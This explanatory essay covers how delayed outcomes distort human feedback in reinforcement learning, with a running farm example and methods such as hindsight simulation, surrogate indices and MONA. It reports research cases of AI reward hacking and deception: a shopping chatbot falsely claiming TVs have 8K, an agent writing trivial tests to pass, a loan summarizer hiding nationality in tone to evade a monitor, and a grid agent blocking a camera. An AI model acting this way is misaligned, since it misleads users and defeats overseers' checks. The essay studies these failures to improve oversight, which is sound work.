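Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students a series of plotless film clips, some pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and some unpleasant. Each clip had a short version and one about three times as long. The short pleasant clips averaged 37 seconds and the long ones 111 seconds, but the students rated their overall pleasure nearly the same, 50 out of 100 for the short clips and 53 for the long ones. Across all the clips, length had only a small effect on the ratings, a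 result the researchers call duration neglect. Changes in how the students felt from moment to moment entirely explained that small effect.

Fredrickson and Kahneman also describe an experiment by Varey and Kahneman (1992) that is closer to a rater's job, because people judged someone else's experience. They read discomfort ratings from 0 to 10 that another person had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it adds five more minutes of discomfort to the same experience. The longer series has a higher total (19 compared with 15) but a lower average of its worst and last ratings (6 compared with 8). This peak-end average accounted for 94% of the variation in people's judgments, and duration explained another 3%.

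Later research has largely confirmed the pattern. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 results in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end measure and people's overall judgments. Duration had almost no effect. The average of all the moments predicted judgments about as well as the peak and the end did, so the evidence that people don't add up the moments is stronger than the evidence for the peak-end rule.

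The experiments described here were about pleasure and discomfort, so applying them to comparisons of an agent's behavior is an inference. If raters do give extra weight to the end of a clip, they would take the poor harvest seriously in a two-year clip of the farm that ends with it. They might be more forgiving if the clip ran another month and ended with a freshly planted field, so their verdict would depend partly on where the software cut the clip.

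Duration neglect would raise an agent's ratings whenever the harm it causes is mild but lasts a long time. Ten harvests that are each 10% short lose as much of the crop, before discounting, as one that fails completely. A rater who remembers the worst moment would find the single failure much worse, so an agent could get better ratings by letting the soil decline slowly. This extrapolates from the experiments, which varied the length of whole episodes, while raters usually compare clips of equal length that contain longer or shorter bad periods.

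The format of the record may affect how raters judge it. In three experiments, Liersch and McKenzie (2009, *Duration neglect by numbers*) found that duration neglect can disappear when people see discomfort ratings in a graph instead of a list. A graph of yields over ten years might similarly help a rater notice a slow decline that would be easy to miss in video.

Longer clips also increase the risk of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out even when luck determined the result. This bias would lead raters to give more weight to late outcomes, which would counter the method's usual tendency to favor early ones. But it would also make them reward lucky gambles. Suppose the agent cancels the flood insurance on a farm that floods once in 50 years. Nearly all two-year clips would show no flood and money saved on insurance, so raters who judge by outcomes would approve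 of the decision.

### When raters reward progress

Sometimes raters give distant goals plenty of weight, so the agent learns faster. In the racing game Enduro, an agent has to pass other cars, which it rarely manages while its driving is still random. A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, therefore had trouble learning the game from its score. The method of Christiano and colleagues had the same trouble when a program supplied the answers, because its answers depended only on the points scored in each clip. Human raters tended to reward any progress toward passing a car. With their answers, the agent did better than A3C and about as well as DQN, another standard algorithm.

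Something similar happened with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright", and the agent learned considerably better from their answers than from the program's, even though the true reward already included a bonus for staying upright. In both tasks, raters gave the agent credit early for something that would help it later, so it did not have to discover the whole connection by itself.

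These successes show that short clips do not always lead to short-sighted training. In the earlier formula, w can be high when a distant goal has early signs that raters can see and understand. In Enduro, the next car is on the screen, and anyone can tell whether the agent is catching up. A green cover crop in November is just as visible, but raters will count it as progress only if they know what it does for the soil.

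## Letting raters see later outcomes, real or simulated

Raters give foresight feedback before seeing an outcome, so they have to predict it. They give hindsight feedback after seeing the outcome, whether real or simulated by a computer. Hindsight feedback requires less knowledge from raters. For example, a rater who knows nothing about cover crops can still judge the decision to sow one after seeing the harvests that followed. Hindsight also makes raters harder to mislead, since an agent can usually change what people expect more easily than what happens.

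### What an agent can inflate

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define both kinds of feedback for an AI system that gives advice. A user talks to the system, acts on the advice and lives with the result. Write z for the user's state of mind after the conversation, s for the actual state of the world, and U(s, z) for the utility the user can expect from then on. In slightly simplified notation, the two values are

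$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[U(s, z)\right], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}\left[U(s, z)\right]$$

Here b is the user's belief about the world, and P is the corresponding estimate from a world model, a program that simulates what happens next from its own information w. The conversation shapes z, which affects what the user does in both the foresight and hindsight values. In the foresight value, z also affects how well the user expects that action to turn out.

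Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. Liang and colleagues assign a utility of 0 to buying nothing and −1 to buying a product that fails the requirement. The utility of buying a suitable product is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one has a utility of 1. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer buys nothing and gets 0. If it claims that two of the televisions have 8K, the customer buys the cheaper of the two, expecting a utility of 1, and gets −1. The lie therefore scores 1 point higher than the truth under foresight feedback and 1 point lower under hindsight feedback. In the experiments, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback made this false claim, while one trained on hindsight feedback said that none of the televisions had 8K.

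This protection requires a simulator that doesn't rely on what the agent says. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, because a language model that has just read that the television has 8K might simulate a satisfied owner. They argue that the simulator's errors then don't depend on the agent's statements, so the agent has no reason to try to influence them. But the agent can still exploit existing errors. If the simulator wrongly predicts that one brand lasts for decades, a chatbot can gain by steering customers toward that brand without saying anything false. Raters also remember the conversation when they judge the outcome, so they may still give the agent some credit for being charming.

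### A shopping assistant trained on hindsight

In RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), the rater sees a simulated outcome before making the usual comparison. In the main experiment, each scenario offered three products with eight features each, which only the chatbot could see. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, talked to the chatbots of two different stores and decided in each whether to buy something. The same model then simulated the outcome, such as whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. The simulated customer saw this outcome before choosing the store with the better service. In the control condition, it chose right after the conversations.

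The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each task and used them to train smaller chatbots. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on immediate feedback with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm received ratings of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' true utility was −0.71. With hindsight feedback, the rating was 0.41 and the utility 0.18. When the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, less accurately, the utility was still 0.12. The pattern was the same for restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses.

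Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people recruited online. Participants received a shopping requirement, asked a chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which determined the regret rate.

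| Chatbot trained on | Rating at once | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company looking only at those would have had no reason to suspect that one chatbot was much worse for its customers. The differences in the other three columns were all statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

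Real people evaluated the finished chatbots, but a language model supplied all the preferences that trained them. In a separate check, the model's preference matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios tested, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. With only ten scenarios, a judge that agreed with the majority 74% of the time would still match all ten about once in 20 tries.

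The delay was also very short. Participants finished the whole session in a median of 4 minutes and 54 seconds, and the outcome was one fact about a simulated purchase. The study is good evidence that seeing outcomes counteracts false claims, but it didn't test outcomes that develop slowly or that raters find hard to interpret.

Liang and colleagues also report a case where training on hindsight feedback failed. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and both the $950 and $770 models had them. The chatbot named only the more expensive one, and the customer bought it. The outcome looked fine because the dishwasher met the requirement, but the customer did not learn that they could have saved $180. Seeing the outcome of one decision does not show what the alternatives would have led to.

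Raters also need to see far enough ahead. If they see the N steps after a decision, the part they don't see can change the difference in utility between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With the farm's discount factor of 0.999 per day, one year of hindsight leaves 69% of the largest possible error, and two years leave 48%. Getting below 10% takes more than six years. These figures are for the worst case, and two years would be enough to show the first poor harvest.

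### Waiting for the real outcome

Simulation avoids exposing anyone to the consequences of bad advice, but real outcomes don't depend on the quality of a simulator. Gebreegziabher and colleagues ran a small test of waiting for real outcomes, using a browser extension they built. Follow-up ratings came an average of 44 hours after the first ones. A rating collected right after the conversation could not have reflected what one participant learned later. The participant had confidently passed ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy on to colleagues, one of whom pointed out that the policy had been repealed.

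The pilot tested whether delayed judgments can be collected, but nobody has yet trained a model on them. Most conversations never got a second rating, and when a related email triggered one, the person had not necessarily acted on the advice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues can't tell whether the later ratings were more accurate or partly reflected hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once it has happened. Two weeks is also too short to see the results of a career change or an investment.

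A longer wait also makes the judgment more outdated, because the agent keeps changing in the meantime. If the farm agent updates its policy every week, a judgment that takes two years arrives 104 updates late.

Such a judgment is still partly useful. If a field yielded less two years after the agent left it bare, we learn something about soil that holds whichever version of the agent was in charge. But late judgments don't cover anything the agent has only recently started doing. If it finds a new way to save money that damages the soil, it can benefit from the savings for two years before it is first penalized, and by then it may have found another way to do the same.

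Companies that run websites and apps have the same difficulty when they test product changes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. In many long experiments, engineers keep improving the feature they are testing, so the result reflects a series of versions. An algorithm can also change without being edited, by learning from new data. How to work out the effect of the final version, or of any single improvement, remains an open question.

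### Early measures in place of late outcomes

A developer who can't wait may look for an early measurement that predicts the late outcome, as cancer researchers use tumor size as a stand-in for survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several such measurements, called surrogates, into one prediction. Their method needs two sets of data. The first contains early measurements and late outcomes, for example from farms that have kept records for years. It provides the surrogate index, which is the expected late outcome Y for given early measurements S and background characteristics X:

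$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid S = s,\, X = x\right]$$

The second comes from an experiment that has run only long enough to provide the early measurements. The estimated long-term effect is the difference in the average index between the treated and untreated groups.

Suppose that on ordinary farms, each extra point on a spring soil test goes with 4,000 dollars more income from a harvest two years later. If an experiment shows that sowing a cover crop adds 5 points, the index predicts a gain of 20,000 dollars. The agent could receive that predicted gain as its reward in spring instead of two years later.

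The estimate is correct under three assumptions. First, nothing that influences the outcome may also determine who gets the treatment, which random assignment ensures. Second, the link between early measurements and late outcomes has to be the same in both sets of data. The third assumption, surrogacy, is the hardest to meet. It requires that the treatment provide no further information about the late outcome once the early measurements and background characteristics are known. In practice, the treatment has to affect the late outcome only through the early measurements. Smaller school classes, for example, may raise later earnings by improving skills that test scores don't capture. Researchers can't detect such a failure from the two sets of data, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome.

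Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training program in California, using nine years of data from four locations. They hid the long-term results for one location, Riverside, and the information about who had received training at the other three. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the program's effect on average employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct estimate's. They don't expect six quarters to be enough for every question, and propose building a library of surrogates that have worked in several studies.

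Evidence from online platforms is also fairly encouraging. Sigerson and colleagues report that in 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Most participants in the workshop thought that effects rarely change from good to bad. The exceptions mostly involved pricing, aggressive attempts to make money from players of online games, and the quality of content. When Facebook removed some of its quality signals, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above that of a comparison group after three months.

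These results come from changes that engineers proposed, often for reasons other than raising the surrogate, whereas an agent trained on a surrogate searches for whatever raises it. Suppose the farm agent discovers that a fast-acting fertilizer, applied just before the spring test, also adds 5 points but washes out within a month. Surrogacy fails here, because the index rises by 20,000 dollars but the later harvest doesn't change. Nobody on the ordinary farms used fertilizer this way, so their records linked high readings to good harvests.

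Sigerson and colleagues call this "metric gaming" and give a similar example. Engagement after 7 days may have predicted engagement after 60 days in past experiments, but it can stop doing so once a team starts sending users a notification every 7 days. Training makes such failures more likely because the actions that break this correlation are often the easiest way to get a high score.

Surrogates can mislead even without gaming. Careful farmers may have both better soil tests and better harvests because they do many things well. If so, raising the test score alone will improve harvests less than the records suggest. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such hidden common causes can inflate estimates of the long-term effect. They can even hide a loss, as when a change increases short-term engagement but fewer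 users stay in the long run.

A soil test is safer as evidence of a field's value than as a reward. An agent that uses soil readings only as evidence will eventually correct its estimate of the field's value when a poor harvest comes. If the reading is the reward, a poor harvest leads to no correction unless somebody refits the index. Sigerson and colleagues recommend running at least some long experiments to check surrogates, and conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long experiment.

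### Choosing which consequences count

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. They call the usual comparisons "human prejudgement", because an expert approves or rejects an action without seeing its effects. Their main objection is that an agent gets no reward for finding a better strategy if raters don't recognize it, so the agent can't go far beyond what people already know.

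They propose "grounded" rewards, which are signals from the environment, such as exam results, crop yields or carbon dioxide levels. People can provide grounded rewards too. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it tasted good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. Hindsight feedback on a real outcome is therefore grounded, while a simulated outcome is only as well grounded as the simulator.

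The argument is strong where raters' forecasts are poor, as with the maize fields in Zimbabwe. But somebody still has to choose which consequences count. Silver and Sutton's long list of possible signals includes profit, yields and energy consumption. Each would lead the farm agent to manage the land differently, and none of them accounts for the neighbor's drinking water. They propose that the adjustable reward network described earlier select and combine the signals that fit a user's broad goal. They believe people could often correct a bad reward step by step in this way, before it did great damage, though they acknowledge that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

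Byrnes doubts that this would work with very capable agents. In his reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he points out that an agent rewarded for the steps counted by a user's fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If user satisfaction is part of the reward, the agent could pressure users into giving good feedback. Byrnes argues that a flexible mix of 100 signals is no safer if every possible mix rewards something harmful. Silver and Sutton's method would let people correct mistakes they notice in time, so the disagreement is largely about whether a capable agent would let people notice and correct its mistakes.

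Delay makes those corrections harder, even with an agent that doesn't resist them. If damage takes two years to appear, users have no reason to complain before then. Many grounded signals are also early measurements. If a person wants to be healthy at 80, this month's resting heart rate is a surrogate for that outcome, so someone must also choose when to measure the consequences. Silver and Sutton accept that learning from the physical world takes time, and suggest that this may slow AI self-improvement.

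### Simulating a year

If real outcomes take too long and early measurements are unreliable, a developer could simulate a whole year instead. However, the shopping experiment needed to simulate only one purchase, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a language model may not capture processes with many stages, where one effect leads to another.

Small errors can grow over many stages. Suppose a simulator makes a new error of size ε each day, always in the same direction, and a share L of the previous day's error carries over. After n days, the total error is

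$$e_n = \varepsilon\left(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}\right) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1}$$

or nε if L is exactly 1. The quantities in the table are illustrations.

| Carried over each day | Possible example | Error after 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Soil moisture, which rain and drainage keep resetting | 10 ε |
| 100% | Nutrients, which accumulate or run down | 365 ε |
| 101% | A pest that multiplies | 3,678 ε |

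The same simulator can therefore be reliable for some effects of a decision and useless for others. If daily errors are random instead of always in the same direction, they partly cancel, and the typical total error in the second row would be only about 19 times the daily error.

A simulation can also get people's reactions wrong. The simulated shoppers' decisions matched real ones 95% of the time. If a simulated year included one such decision a week and the errors were independent, only about 7% of simulated years would match a real person's decisions every week.

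Comparing two options doesn't require an exact forecast. A developer can simulate both with the same weather and prices, so that many errors affect both equally and cancel. Simulating each year many times also reduces outcome bias, because a single lucky result no longer decides the verdict. But repetition doesn't help if the simulator is wrong about the effect that matters. In the English wheat data, unfertilized fields yielded far more in the first year than in the long-running experiment. A simulator trained only on first-year results would predict that fertilizer hardly matters, and raters would mistake that forecast for an outcome.

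Somebody therefore has to check the simulator. For conversations, this is fairly easy because the real continuation is often on record. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes a method that has a language model play a particular user, compares the simulated conversation with the real one, and uses the differences to improve the description of that user. Several recent tests suggest that simulated people still need such checks:

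- *TellOnce* (2026) compared a simulated user with records of five AI researchers correcting a coding agent. When a researcher had made a correction, the simulated user identified the preference behind it about 67% of the time.
- In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), language models that had seen examples of a particular rater's judgments predicted that rater's other choices 48% to 51% of the time, where random guessing would get 33%.
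- *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) had a language model predict which of two options individual buyers would prefer, and concluded that it was too inaccurate to replace human evaluation reliably.

These tests concern individuals, whose choices are harder to predict than the majority opinion Liang and colleagues used in their check. They also cover only single choices or short exchanges, so they are no evidence that a simulator could predict someone's behavior over a year.

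A developer could use old records to check the simulator's long-term predictions more quickly, by giving it the farm's data from five years ago and comparing its predictions with the harvests since then. This works for practices that farmers have already used. But training will push the agent toward practices whose results the simulator overestimates, and those may be ones no farmer has tried. To find out whether such a practice works, someone would have to try it on a few fields and wait for the harvests.

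## Judging plans in advance and long records with help

Trying a new farming practice on a few fields takes years, and a simulator can be wrong about exactly the effect that matters. Raters can also judge a plan before the agent acts on it. Their judgments then depend entirely on their forecasts, but a one-page plan can describe what the agent intends to do for the next two years, which a two-second clip cannot. After the agent has worked for months, a full record of its behavior exists, but nobody has time to read it all, so raters need help reading it.

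### Rating behavior that has not happened

In the usual training loop, raters judge only what the agent has already done. If pumping has never let salt water into the farm's well, no clip shows it, and the reward model has to extrapolate how bad it would be from ratings of other events. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed asking raters about imagined behavior instead.

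Their method, ReQueST, begins with an agent that acts at random while a neural network learns to predict what each action leads to. With this network, software composes trajectories that never took place. It searches for a trajectory τ that maximizes

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

J measures how informative the rater's answer is likely to be, p is the probability the network assigns to the trajectory, and λ sets the weight given to realism. If λ is zero, the imagined behavior can be incomprehensible to people. If λ is very high, the software produces only ordinary behavior, from which the reward model learns little.

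The software uses four versions of J, which produce trajectories on which several reward models disagree, trajectories that the current reward model scores highest, trajectories that it scores lowest, and trajectories unlike any that raters have seen. The highest-scoring ones can reveal behavior that the reward model overrates before the agent tries it. Raters then label every step as good, neutral or unsafe, although Reddy and colleagues note that raters could also compare pairs.

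In a navigation task, the reward model learned to recognize every unsafe state, and the finished agent never entered one. With methods adapted from earlier work, the reward model recognized no unsafe states, and the agent failed 75% of the time. The raters were programs, so the tests don't show how well people judge imagined behavior.

The imagined futures are also only as accurate as the network that predicts them. A network trained on a few months of random farming would have learned nothing about how soil changes over two years, so the harvests it imagines might all look fine. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) warn in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that generated videos of situations new to the agent may leave out important details or make no sense to people. Describing such situations in words may be more practical. They also suggest dividing an agent into a planner,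 which writes a plan that people can read and approve, and an executor, which carries it out. The plan could be as general as a business plan or as detailed as a recipe.

### Approval in place of later reward

Even if people approve the plan, the agent may still train on the rewards that follow, and it can then discover plans that look harmless but raise its measured reward in ways nobody understands. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) therefore removes those later rewards from training. An overseer (a rater or whoever else supplies the reward) estimates how much each action improves the agent's future prospects, and the agent trains on that estimate.

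An ordinary agent learns to pick the action with the highest sum of immediate and expected later rewards:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\right] \right)$$

MONA replaces the second term with the overseer's approval, r^A, and keeps the immediate reward, r^I:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \right)$$

This is the same as training with a discount factor of zero on a reward that already includes someone's view of the future.

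On the farm, skipping the cover crop has an immediate reward of 3, in thousands of dollars. An overseer who knows about soil would add an approval of −9.6, the discounted value of losing 20 in two years. The total is −6.6, the same as the advantage calculated at the beginning, so the agent learns to sow the cover crop. It learns this on the day of the decision, so it doesn't have to connect a harvest with something it did 730 days earlier or need 144 years of harvests to detect the loss.

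But an overseer who expects a later loss of only 5 would give an approval of −2.4, for a total of 0.6, and the agent would learn to skip. An ordinary agent would eventually learn not to skip after enough poor harvests, but a MONA agent would keep skipping unless the overseer noticed the poor harvests and changed their mind. How well raters forecast therefore matters even more with MONA than with the usual method.

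### What MONA prevents

MONA is meant to prevent what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together. For example, the farm agent might move the soil probe to the richest corner of a field in spring, then neglect the rest of the field all summer and still get good readings. An ordinary agent can learn this because the later readings count toward the value of moving the probe. Under MONA they don't count, so the agent moves the probe only if that looks useful to the overseer.

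Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control the later ones too. A MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the action it is taking now.

They tested the method in three simple settings, giving both kinds of agent the same rewards at each step.

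In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It was rewarded for writing correct test cases, and then for how many of them its program passed. The ordinary agent learned to write correct but trivial test cases, such as ones that all had the same answer. Its programs passed these but did badly on separate, better tests. The MONA agent got a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model at the start that it was a bad programmer.

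In the second, the same model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time. The ordinary agent learned to pass on the nationality through the tone of the summary. It called a Welsh teacher's debt-to-income ratio "very low", but for an English teacher with identical finances it warned of "very little disposable income". A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's decisions got much worse, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same. The MONA agent scored roughly as well as an agent can without using nationality.

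The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earned 1 point, each step subtracted 0.01, and the game ended when the camera detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. Its approvals came from the values of a policy that already behaved well. When the researchers added a lot of random noise to those values, the MONA agent completed the task less reliably, but an agent that planned a few steps ahead could still complete it without blocking the camera.

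These tests are good evidence that MONA removes the incentive it is meant to remove. But two of the three tests had only two steps, and in all three the overseer judged each step well enough to produce decent behavior. An overseer of a farm would have to approve hundreds of steps whose effects last for years.

### Why hindsight brings the problem back

In another version of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues based the agent's approval on an outcome, namely whether a fixed copy of the model made the right loan decision after the agent wrote its summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, even though it was trained on one step at a time.

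This is a warning about hindsight feedback, including simulated hindsight as in RLHS. Hindsight lets raters catch a single false claim, like the one about the television, but it also leads them to reward anything that makes the outcome look good, whether or not they understand why. Farquhar and colleagues prefer foresight feedback for very capable systems and would handle single misleading steps in other ways.

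Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approvals. The safest but most restrictive is for overseers to ask whether the action would help them finish the job themselves, which requires them to be able to complete the whole plan. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often work better to ask how useful the action is if the agent carries on. An overseer could also consult a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on the result. But traders who noticed the hidden nationality in a summary would bet that the decision would be correct, and the overseer would unknowingly approve the trick. At the other end of the range, the overseer waits for the real outcome and bases the approval on it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

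### The price of approval

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have approved it. Suppose an odd sequence of crops would raise the farm's income by a third after three years, for reasons no agronomist understands. An ordinary agent might discover this by trial and error, but a MONA agent's reward would reflect only the cost of the seed and the overseer's low opinion of the plan. Silver and Sutton object to human prejudgment for the same reason.

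The agent can still do better than its overseer, since recognizing a good action is often easier than thinking of one. It could also explain its idea before the overseer decides, but this gives it another chance to mislead the overseer. A compromise is to count the real rewards of the next M steps and use approval for everything after that. A larger M generally makes the agent more capable and gives it more room for multi-step tricks. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow. They don't recommend it for current systems, because they think people can usually detect and correct those systems' tricks.

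MONA also doesn't stop an agent from doing something harmful in a single step, so each step has to be small enough for the overseer to judge. An overseer who approves a two-year farm plan as a whole is treating two years of decisions as one step, and can give full approval to parts of the plan they misunderstand.

### How well people and models judge plans

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared AI models with experienced researchers as judges of one kind of plan, proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, generated the proposals. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

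The researchers often disagreed about which proposal was better. Their estimated agreement was 53% before the discussions, and 68% for judgments made after discussion and with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, where estimated agreement was 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of those pairs. Most other models were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

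The margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points in either direction. If the pairs were independent, someone flipping a coin would match at least 60% of the labels about once in 26 tries. The results therefore don't establish which model is best, and they give no sign that generally stronger models are better at this task. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. For proposals answering the same question, Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models gave too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it.

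The test is weaker evidence of whether anyone can foresee how a plan will turn out. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the 77% measures how often researchers agree, and they could all be wrong about the same proposal. Their forecasts could be more or less accurate than that. Both sides may also have needed more time. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers spent about 10 minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and noted that Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web.

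*TastyBench*, an early-stage project, asked language models to read summaries of two research papers and predict which would collect citations faster. The models did poorly, but they are no longer current, and the project's researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of quality. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *SoundnessBench* that benchmarks rarely test whether a model can recognize a workable research idea before anyone spends time on it.

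A year-long farm plan is in some ways harder to judge than a research proposal, because weather, prices and other people's decisions all affect it, but farmers have tried most practices before and can look up the results, which makes judging easier. The evidence so far gives little reason to let an AI overseer approve unfamiliar long-term plans on its own. It also suggests that human overseers should discuss a plan with each other before they score it.

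### Helpers for the rater

When the agent has already acted, raters can rely less on forecasts, but they may have to review a record that covers many months. Leike and colleagues propose training other agents to help the raters. They say people may need this help partly because some effects are delayed, such as those of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem.

Their method, recursive reward modeling, trains a series of agents. Raters train the first agent on a task simple enough to judge without help. That agent then helps them judge a second agent on a harder task, the second helps them judge a third, and so on. An agent can help by summarizing data, checking facts or solving part of the problem. On the farm, raters might first train one helper to read soil tests and another to check invoices. They could then use the helpers' reports to judge how well the main agent had managed the farm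 for a year.

The method assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it, and that each helper's task is simpler than the task it helps to judge. Raters also have to divide the evaluation so that the parts cover everything. If the helpers report on profit, yields and soil but nobody checks the neighbor's drinking water, the agent may pollute it if that improves something they do check. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could list things to check and another could look for gaps. They leave open whether mistakes by early helpers lead to larger mistakes later in the series.

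### Summarizing a book in stages

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to novels. Its model, GPT-3, could read only 2,048 tokens at once, while the books in training averaged more than 100,000 words.

Software cut each book into passages, and the model summarized each one with its summaries of earlier passages as context. The software then joined the summaries in groups of about ten or more, and the model summarized each group. These steps were repeated until only one summary remained, shrinking the text by a factor of 5 to 10 each time. Human raters wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and Wu and colleagues used these to train a reward model and then the summarizer, much as in 2017. Raters judging a later stage read the shorter summaries instead of the book. If they had read whole books, each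 judgment would have cost more than 50 times as much.

To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and scored summaries of it from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15% got a 5, scores that human summaries also sometimes received. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than human ones, and many read like lists of events. Scores for whole books were also lower than those for any single stage, because the final summary contained mistakes from every earlier stage.

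One cause was missing context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the model described this as a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter shows that he was asking her to dance. Wu and colleagues expect similar trouble with mysteries, where the importance of an early detail becomes clear only at the end. A theme can also be lost if it consists of many small hints, such as signs of growing resentment, that are each too minor for a chapter summary.

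The training did little to correct such omissions. Raters compared each summary only with the text the model had summarized at that stage, so a rater at a later stage could not notice what an earlier summary had left out. The reward for the final summary also did not affect the training of the earlier ones. If the summary of chapter 2 left out a clue, its reward did not depend on whether the reader needed that clue in chapter 40.

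The same thing could happen to the farm's cover crop. A daily log of 500 words adds up to 365,000 words in two years, and three rounds of shortening by a factor of 10 reduce it to 365. If a routine entry from the first November, such as "left the north field bare", has a 50% chance of surviving each round, it has a one in eight chance of reaching the final page. The rater will almost certainly read about the poor harvest, but probably not about the bare field that caused it.

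Today's models can read far more at once, so they can summarize a long log in fewer stages. A helper that keeps the original log can also search it again after the poor harvest, using a question such as "What did the agent do differently in this field?" This works if someone asks the right question, but it doesn't help before the harm has happened, because nothing yet marks the bare field as important.

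Dividing a record into parts can also hide problems that no single part contains. Suppose a helper checks the farm's water use every week and flags any increase above 5%. If pumping grows by 1% a week, the helper never flags it, but after two years the farm pumps 2.8 times as much as at the start. An overseer who approves each week's pumping under MONA could make the same mistake. Farquhar and colleagues' programming test produced a real example. Each step looked fine, because every test case was correct and the program passed them all, but the program didn't solve the problem. To catch such cases, someone has to judge the whole as well as the parts, for instance by comparing this year's water use with that of two years ago.

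### Choosing which moments to watch

Instead of a summary in words, raters could watch a selection of important moments. Amir and Amir introduced an algorithm for this in 2018, called HIGHLIGHTS. It builds a summary from a fixed number of short clips, as *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) explains. The algorithm measures the importance of a state by how much the agent's choice there matters. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives the formula:

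$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Q is the agent's estimate of the return after each action. While the agent runs in a simulation, the algorithm keeps the states with the largest gap in Q between the best and worst actions, and the moments around them. A later version also avoids filling the summary with similar scenes.

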